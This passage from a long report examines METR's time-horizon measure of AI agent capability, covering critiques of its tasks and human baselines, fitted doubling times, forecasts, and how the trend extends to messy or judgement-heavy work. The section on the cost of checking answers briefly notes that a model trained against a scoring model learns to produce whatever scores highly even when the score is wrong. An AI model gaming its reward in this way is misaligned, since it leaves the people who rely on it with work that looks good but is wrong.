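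The models' failures are better evidence about agency. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that wasn't working, while o1 did this in only 2. Noticing that a plan has failed and changing it is part of agency, so on this evidence agency did improve along with the horizon. But o1 gave up too early or submitted unchecked work in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4, which may be because o1's failures came on harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found improvements in logical reasoning and tool use. The horizon combines all of these abilities, and nobody has worked out how much of its growth is due to each.

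Human time doesn't predict success everywhere, either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. *BRIDGE* (2026) first estimates how difficult tasks are from models' results, then calibrates that scale to human time. This could avoid the need to time people on every new benchmark, but it still relies on difficulty and human time rising together.

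### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is beyond repair. Some of his criticisms are about the tasks, and he credits METR with listing most of these criticisms itself. A program scores every task, so none depends on judging what a client would like. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they seldom have to ration a resource, a single mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt, and the environment doesn't change between their actions. Witkin adds that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

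METR's researchers accept that the tasks are cleaner than real work. Kwa gives another reason to expect the horizon to overstate what models can do, which is that developers train them heavily on tasks that a program can score. A benchmark made of such tasks would avoid this only if it were more realistic than the developers' own training tasks. Rein defends the focus on software partly because METR's main worries about AI involve software, cybersecurity and AI research. He also thinks that if the methods developers use to improve models in these fields are general, applying them elsewhere may be fairly easy, though METR's suite can't test that.

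Witkin's more serious criticism is about the people who were timed on the tasks. Most of HCAST's participants came through METR employees' professional networks, and the original measure used only about three successful attempts per task. Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and the hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly. One bonus rewarded speed, but only the fastest person on each task received it.

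Other choices biased the times downwards. METR discarded failed attempts, so a task that most people failed after many hours could get its length from the one person who finished quickly. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess, or to give up early and move on to a task they were more likely to complete. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but when it calculated their time horizon by the method it uses for models, the result was only about an hour and a half, which it considers artificially low. Because there are errors in both directions, nobody can say whether the lengths are too long or too short overall, except in comparison with people who already know the code.

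The usual defence is that such errors affect every model alike and so leave the rate of growth unchanged. Witkin replies that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. Specialists might need only slightly less time for a one-minute task but far less for an eight-hour one. If so, METR has overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and has therefore overstated the growth.

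His reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends on where the error lies. If eight-hour tasks should really count as two hours, one-second tasks are right, and the error grows evenly in between, then the scale from one second to eight hours covers 12.8 doublings instead of 14.8, and a seven-month doubling time becomes about eight months. If instead everything up to an hour is right and the whole error lies between one hour and eight, the three doublings in that range shrink to one, and recent progress has been a third as fast as it looked.

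METR's own checks answer only part of Witkin's objection. Kwa and colleagues multiplied the task lengths by random factors and found that the projected dates hardly changed, but random errors tend to cancel out, so this test doesn't rule out the effect of a bias shared across tasks. Kwa argues that even an error that grew with task length would matter little, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. He also relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. In the newer set of tasks, 29% have expert estimates instead of measured times. Witkin's objection is therefore weak against the long-run trend but fairly strong against claims about the last few doublings.

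### Equal steps on the axis

It is a mistake to treat a model's time horizon as an amount of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. If minutes of horizon were units of ability, the gain between these two models, both released in 2025, would be larger than all the progress in AI up to GPT-5, which hardly anyone believes. The same problem arises with any quantity that more than doubles, because the increase is larger than the previous total.

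Counting doublings instead of minutes is more sensible, but doublings aren't necessarily equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that some were smaller than others. They also see no reason to expect the nearly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Tasks that take weeks might be only a little harder than tasks that take days, or much harder.

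The exponential trend may reflect how people work more than how AI improves. The time people need seems to multiply as tasks get harder for them. Suppose that each equal step in difficulty doubles that time, and that models gain one step of ability every seven months. Their time horizon will then double every seven months, even though their ability rises linearly. Differences between people fit this explanation. The maintainer finished in 5 minutes a task that took a contractor 81, but few people would conclude that she was sixteen times as able.

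The time-horizon scale stops measuring capability at its upper end. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to complete tasks of any length at least half the time would have an infinite 50% horizon. Its capabilities would still be limited, and people might still do many things better.

Forecasting when AI will complete month-long software projects requires only the time horizon, not a measure of general ability. But claims that AI is getting exponentially more capable, or that one year brought twice as much progress as another, assume that equal steps in the horizon correspond to equal steps in ability, and METR's data don't establish this.

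### Ordering, rate and level

The measure can rank models if their time horizons are far enough apart. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are more reliable than that interval suggests, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

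The measure's strongest result is the rate of change over many years. GPT-2's horizon might be half a second or three seconds, but this sixfold difference only changes the doubling time from about 5.4 months to 6.7, based on a line from GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025, whose horizon was about 110 minutes. Kwa regards this slope, and the date it implies for month-long tasks, as the paper's most important estimates. But the slope describes self-contained software and research tasks that a program can score, and it becomes less certain over short periods or when the tasks change. METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks added to its suite in January 2026 probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

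The absolute level is much less certain. It depends on whose completion times are used, and the contractors' times would put it 5 to 18 times higher than the maintainers'. At seven months per doubling, switching to the maintainers' times would delay any given milestone by 16 to 29 months. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and the best public models' time horizons now exceed that.

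The length of the time horizon also depends on the success rate required. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR calculates them for a task of typical difficulty, without accounting for how widely difficulty varies. That estimate depends on his own statistical model. METR fits its curve to results from all the tasks, which already include the unusually hard ones.

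Nobody has measured time horizons at the higher success rates that many jobs require. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

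## How time horizons have grown and how steady the growth is

The longest time horizon METR has measured for a public model rose from at most a few seconds in 2019 to about 27 hours in November 2026. METR has used three successive sets of tasks. Version 1.0 had 170 tasks, and version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228. The November 2026 results come from a new set, in which many tasks take people far longer. The same model can have quite different horizons on different sets, so comparisons between models are safest within one column of the table. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

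| Model | Released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 0.5 to 3 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min (4.2–18.1) | 5 min (3–10) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | |
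| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 h (5.3–66) | |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | | | Up to 27 h |

GPT-2's figure is the range Kwa thinks possible. Most of the others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the three forecasters in the 2023 debate and now works at METR. Kinniment and colleagues reported the 27-hour figure. METR doesn't measure every model, and its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon.

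### The fitted doubling times

In its first paper, METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months for models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it introduced version 1.1, METR calculated the doubling time for both versions and for three periods, all ending with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
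| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on version 1.1, because those models would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The 196-day figure in the last column is therefore based on their old horizons and the new horizons of later models.

In October 2026, Malo, Yu and Qiu's *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper on whether companies will build software instead of buying it, used METR's public data to estimate that the time horizons of the leading models had doubled every 129 days since 2023. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, on METR's largely software tasks, including the new ones.

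The choice of tasks affects these rates considerably. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. GPT-4's measured horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone drops from 6.2 months to 4.9.

METR points out that the new rate since 2023 lies within the old interval. But that interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Because 155 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 were already in version 1.0, the two estimates should have been closer.

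METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, and individual models' horizons shifted even when the tasks stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small part of the overall change to the new software, and some of these shifts are chance variation between runs.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that models usually failed.

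Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

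METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting an error in its curve fitting. The confidence interval for the revised estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the set takes longer than about 30 hours, so the upper end depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks tested.

Testing the model more often on the same tasks would hardly have helped, because a model's repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of cases, whereas a calculation that treats the attempts as independent predicts about 60%. METR would have needed new tasks to learn much more.

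The lengths of the long tasks were uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Small decisions about the analysis also matter more when so few tasks are informative. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. An uneven error like this also changes the doubling time slightly. Taking 20% off Opus 4.5's horizon and nothing off GPT-4's lengthens the doubling time between them by about 5%.

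METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

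Suitable long tasks may also be rare, because their parts have to depend on one another. Cotra observes that debugging one failing test is a single piece of work, whereas a month-long software project can usually be split into parts that several people can do at once. She suspects that many such projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. One of her colleagues therefore proposed measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team rather than one person.

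METR's new task set adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers. Longer tasks make it possible to tell the best models apart again, but it is also hardest to measure how long they take people.

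### One line, a break or continuous acceleration

Since 2019, the horizon might have followed a single exponential with some noise, it might have switched to a faster exponential around 2024, or its growth rate might have been rising all along. METR's method doesn't favour steady growth, because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, it estimates each model's horizon without using the release date.

The next table gives the doubling time between pairs of models, calculated from the version 1.1 horizons and, for GPT-2, the range of half a second to three seconds.

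| From | To | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-4 | 49 months | 5.6–8.0 months |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 14 months | About 2 years |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 months | 2.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 months | 3.7 months |

A single trend line fits the data poorly. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months, which is shorter than anything in the first row. The evidence for the earlier rate is weak, however, because METR measured only three models from before 2023, mostly on tasks that test knowledge more than agency.

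The case for a break in the trend is stronger. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months) and about tenfold a year afterwards (doubling every 3.6 months). The table fits this fairly well, since it shows little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and a great deal afterwards. But the growth rates between single pairs of models are very uncertain. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4o overlap so much that the horizon might have doubled between them or not grown at all.

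The jump in time horizon after GPT-4o probably doesn't come from the scale used to measure it. In 2024 the best models crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve is almost flat, so a small gain in ability could look like a large gain in horizon. But their rescaled estimates of ability match METR's horizons so closely that any bend in one series also appears in the other.

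Other measures partly support the idea that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models to improve. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. But that test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

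METR's fitted doubling time falls from 196 days to 131 and then 89 as the starting date moves later. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single break to faster growth, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow period. If growth were still speeding up, the doubling time should have kept falling through 2025 and 2026. Instead, the pairs of models give doubling times of 2.6 months and then 3.7, and METR's estimate from November 2026, about 110 days, lies between the earlier figures of 131 and 89. These numbers give no evidence that acceleration has continued, but they come from few models and from different tasks, so they don't rule it out.

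In its first paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The comparison only covered data up to March 2025, so it missed most of the fast growth. METR says on its results page that it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing, and without any, tiny differences in the data would lead to very different ceilings.

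Moss was more sceptical in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data and found that they described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. His main comparison removes one observation at a time and scores how well each curve predicts it from the rest of the data. This is a good test of whether a curve can fill a gap in the record but a weak test of forecasts, because nearly all the removed observations have others on either side.

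Rates for single years are even less certain. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far in 2025. By those figures, growth sped up gradually, with little change in 2024. Five months later, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for 2024 and 2025 together, using new tasks and additional models.

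Even a well-established bend in the trend wouldn't show that AI had begun to improve faster, because equal steps in the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends this objection to every existing measure of AI ability.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may be an estimate or come from three or four people. Errors in these times affect the doubling time only if the errors differ between short and long tasks.

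The blogger ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through to the final results. The reanalysis accounts for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks whose length METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

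The horizons were less stable. Their intervals became 14% wider, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase is expected, because successful attempts alone understate the length of a task that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days, a model would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later.

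ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for those tasks would be too short compared with its times for easy ones, and the horizon would have grown faster than it appears. For example, if GPT-4's horizon is right but Opus 4.5's should be 2.3 times as long, a doubling time of 131 days would become about 111.

Witkin's criticism that METR's participants were too slow, especially on long tasks, implies a bias in the opposite direction. If their slowness made the horizon of Opus 4.5 too long by the same factor, the corrected doubling time would be about 161 days. The range from 111 to 161 days is nearly the same as METR's interval for this period, so a bias of this size would matter about as much as all the uncertainty METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for it.

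### Predictions made in advance

Anyone can find a curve that fits past results, so forecasts made before the results came in are a better test. The table treats METR's fits as forecasts by extending them from the best model of the time, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the 2025 fit and Opus 4.5 (using its version 1.1 horizon) for the three 2026 fits. It also includes two forecasts by Cotra.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted horizon |
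|---|---|---|
| METR's first fit, doubling every 7 months | March 2025 | 8 hours by November 2026 |
| Version 1.1 since 2019, 196 days | January 2026 | 19 hours by November 2026 |
| Version 1.1 since 2023, 131 days | January 2026 | 36 hours by November 2026 |
| Version 1.1 since 2024, 89 days | January 2026 | 89 hours by November 2026 |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 |
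| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 |

The measured figure in November was up to 27 hours. The prediction from METR's first fit was therefore too low by a factor of more than three after less than two years. The prediction from the fastest fit, which used only models from 2024 and 2025, was too high by about the same factor. The fit to data since 2023 came closer. It would have predicted 29 hours if METR's later correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.5 by the full 20%.

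Cotra had started from the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. After METR published its result for Opus 4.6, she wrote on 5 March that her January forecast already seemed much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

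The January forecast has been more accurate so far. If the best horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is within her original range. Reaching 100 hours by then would take nearly two doublings in six weeks.

The result for Opus 4.6 was a weak reason to abandon the forecast. Extending the three version 1.1 fits from Opus 4.5 to the release of Opus 4.6 gives horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours. All three lie within the measured interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with all three rates. Cotra knew the estimate was noisy and said she didn't take it literally. She gave more weight to the number of long tasks Opus 4.6 had solved. She also mentioned agents that had written a C compiler or adapted a large game to run on another system, projects that would take people weeks or months. But those projects had unusually precise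 specifications, and she distinguished them from the kind of task in METR's set.

Her revised guess might still be right about the old tasks, since it referred to work like that in version 1.1. She also doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons at all. METR's own figures suggest that the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks that take people equally long. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from the 5.3 hours of Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 52 hours by November, nearly twice the measured 27 hours. Either the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones would, or Opus 4.5 was above the trend, or growth slowed during 2026. Testing a model on both sets of tasks would help separate these explanations. Until then, the close match between the 131-day fit and the 27 hours could be partly luck.

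Forecasts of sudden changes have done less well. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that larger training runs would make progress in 2025 very fast, possibly producing an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours on the tasks then in use. METR didn't report an estimate above eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

An expected slowdown hasn't appeared either. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. METR's doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. But if that estimate includes models from 2024 and 2025, it could hide a slowdown that began only in 2026.

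## Whether the trend holds for messy work and judgement

The 3.6-month doubling time comes largely from software tasks whose results a program can check. Much paid work can't be checked this way. A manager who picks a product to develop may wait two years to learn whether it sells, and will never find out how the rejected one would have done. If AI is improving at such work as fast as at software, forecasters can use METR's trend and add a delay. If it is improving more slowly, the trend gives dates that are too early, and the error grows the further ahead they forecast.

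### What it costs to check an answer

A verifiable task has a result that can be checked cheaply and automatically, such as writing code that must pass tests. In other work, the outcome may take months to appear, people may disagree about what counts as good, or the check may be too expensive to repeat often. For example, a laboratory can only find out whether a new training method works on a large model by training one.

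This matters because reinforcement learning requires a score for each of a model's many attempts at a task. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 scored attempts. A test program that takes 10 seconds per attempt needs about 280 hours of computer time, which the developer can spread over many machines. An expert who takes half an hour per attempt needs 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A second model could do the scoring, but the first would learn to produce whatever the second scores highly, even when the score is wrong. For this reason, Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it had found in programming and mathematics might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

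METR reports that, even in software, agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when only tests score it. In an experiment it published in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from real projects, but none of it was good enough to add to the project without further work.

For its first paper, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent is acting. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. That suggests their performance on messy work trails their performance on tidy work by a fixed lag, although even METR's messier tasks were tidy compared with a research project.

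### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) took published scores on nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long the questions take people, and fitted the same kind of curve that METR fits to its own tasks. For some benchmarks it had only one overall score per model, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's tasks.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
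|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or website (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon, because video length hardly affects success | |

Computer use was about two years behind the first group. At four months per doubling, that is six doublings, or a factor of 64, so the lag in time and the difference in length describe the same gap. Part of the gap came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which caused 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper.

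Later results show continued progress in this field. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version of the test. On METR's curve with β = 1, going from 40% to 72.7% on tasks of a given length means the horizon has quadrupled. If that gain took about nine months, the doubling time was four and a half months, though the corrections to the test may account for some of the gain.

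Self-driving is the exception, with the slowest growth of the fields METR compared. It was also the only field in which METR used a record of real-world performance instead of a benchmark. One company's cars are a small sample, and driving demands far greater reliability than a 50% success rate, but the slow growth is still some reason to doubt that the trend holds outside benchmarks.

METR acknowledged that people may tend to publish benchmarks in fields where models are about to improve, which would make growth look faster than it is. It also didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. Its data barely covered the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

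### Very large tasks with cheap checks

Agents do best on software projects that are very large but easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the 50% horizon for such projects was between a month and several years. The estimate assumes a good scaffold, a budget similar to the cost of human labour, and a project that needs few new ideas. This horizon is around 20 times the one on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

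Greenblatt gives two reasons for this. Developers can train models on tasks that are easy to check, and the models can also check their own work as they go. An agent can write a large set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. It may make poor decisions along the way, but the tests catch many of them before they do lasting harm. Greenblatt thinks this self-checking matters more than whether developers could score the task in training.

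He tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue when they decided too early that they were done. This shows that agents can make months of progress, a weaker result than completing a project of several years half the time.

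For a research task, Greenblatt asked the agents to improve something that experts had already optimised well, and they made progress equivalent to between a few days and a little over a week of work. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks agents' taste and judgement, meaning their ability to make sensible decisions when the answer isn't obvious, are improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities.

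He suggests this may be because judgement comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and he estimates that it advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If the same ratio applied to time horizons, a time horizon limited by judgement would double every 7 to 11 months instead of every 3.6. But this is one researcher's impression, not a measured trend, and he thought pretraining might speed up in 2026.

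### METR's judgement tasks

In its November 2026 update, METR included tasks that call for judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

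These results differ sharply from those on checkable work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and that models were also improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

Models can improve without producing anything useful, but a yes-or-no verdict hides that progress, as it did with the ten-digit sums. A score of zero therefore doesn't show how close models are to succeeding. The philosophy task is also hard to score because arguments have no answer key, so the result must depend on whose judgements METR took as the standard.

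The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tasks and told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him. Together, the results show that judgement lags behind coding. To measure how fast judgement is improving, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and mark them on a finer scale.

### Work that researchers hand to agents

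AI companies have begun to publish data on real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them, and how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern may work under human direction, so the claim doesn't mean that the agents could be left alone for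 days.

If agency means managing without help, unaided success is the better measure. OpenAI reported unaided success in November, in a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
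| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could bias the comparison in either direction. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks agents do well and stop giving them others, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Agents' success doesn't depend simply on whether the work is code or judgement. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models, even though code is the standard example of checkable work. The tasks may have differed in length, and code for serving models may be hard to test without running it at full scale.

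These data contain a trend. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at their March success rate more than doubled in seven months.

METR's curve gives a more exact figure if one treats each band as a single task length in the middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The curve that passes through both results has a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October, which is one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would be one doubling every 19 months.

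Both calculations use the same four percentages, but their results differ because success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less reliable, since they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But they show that whether real work follows METR's trend may depend on the success rate the work requires.

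### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam based his criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) on success at the 80% level. He began with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, which combines scores from many benchmarks. He used estimates that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons, then compared those horizons with the ones implied by OpenAI's data and by similar data that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon.

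For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also compared the internal horizons with that of the best model from any company on 1 September, estimated at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He added that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted, so the gap was widening.

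One of three objections that Naam lists from critics is that ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, and METR's measurements support this for the largest ratios. METR's best 50% horizon in November was up to 27 hours. At METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, that would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, far below the 26.7 hours that Naam's source estimated two months earlier. Using the lower figure would reduce the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 20 and 35. The objection therefore does little to weaken his comparison of matched models, which gave a ratio of 33, but it weakens any claim of a widening gap that relies on the 26.7-hour estimate.

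Critics have also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of its rivals. Matching the models prevents any such lead from inflating the ratio, but it can't show how well Anthropic's agents do Anthropic's own work. Naam complains that the company has published much less detail than OpenAI.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, for example because the instructions leave something out or the idea behind them doesn't work. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but nobody does this for everyday work. The table shows how such tasks would affect the results of an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour on the possible ones, again using METR's curve with β = 1.

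| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 48 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15% | 42 minutes | About 4 minutes |
| 19% | 37 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 20% | 36 minutes | None |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its true length, while the 50% horizon loses less than a third. A share of 19% would explain a twentyfold gap at 80% success. Impossible tasks would also slow the measured growth of the 80% horizon, because improvement on the other tasks can't raise overall success above the share of tasks that are possible. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. If some tasks are impossible, a person would fail them too, so Naam's ratios would partly measure how people assign work.

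METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR times people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the project, OpenAI would list a much shorter time than METR for the same work. At 50% success, METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data, so this difference alone could explain the whole gap.

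In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and he thought the gap wasn't growing rapidly. Naam's ratios are much larger, but he used a higher success rate.

### Running a shop and finishing a commission

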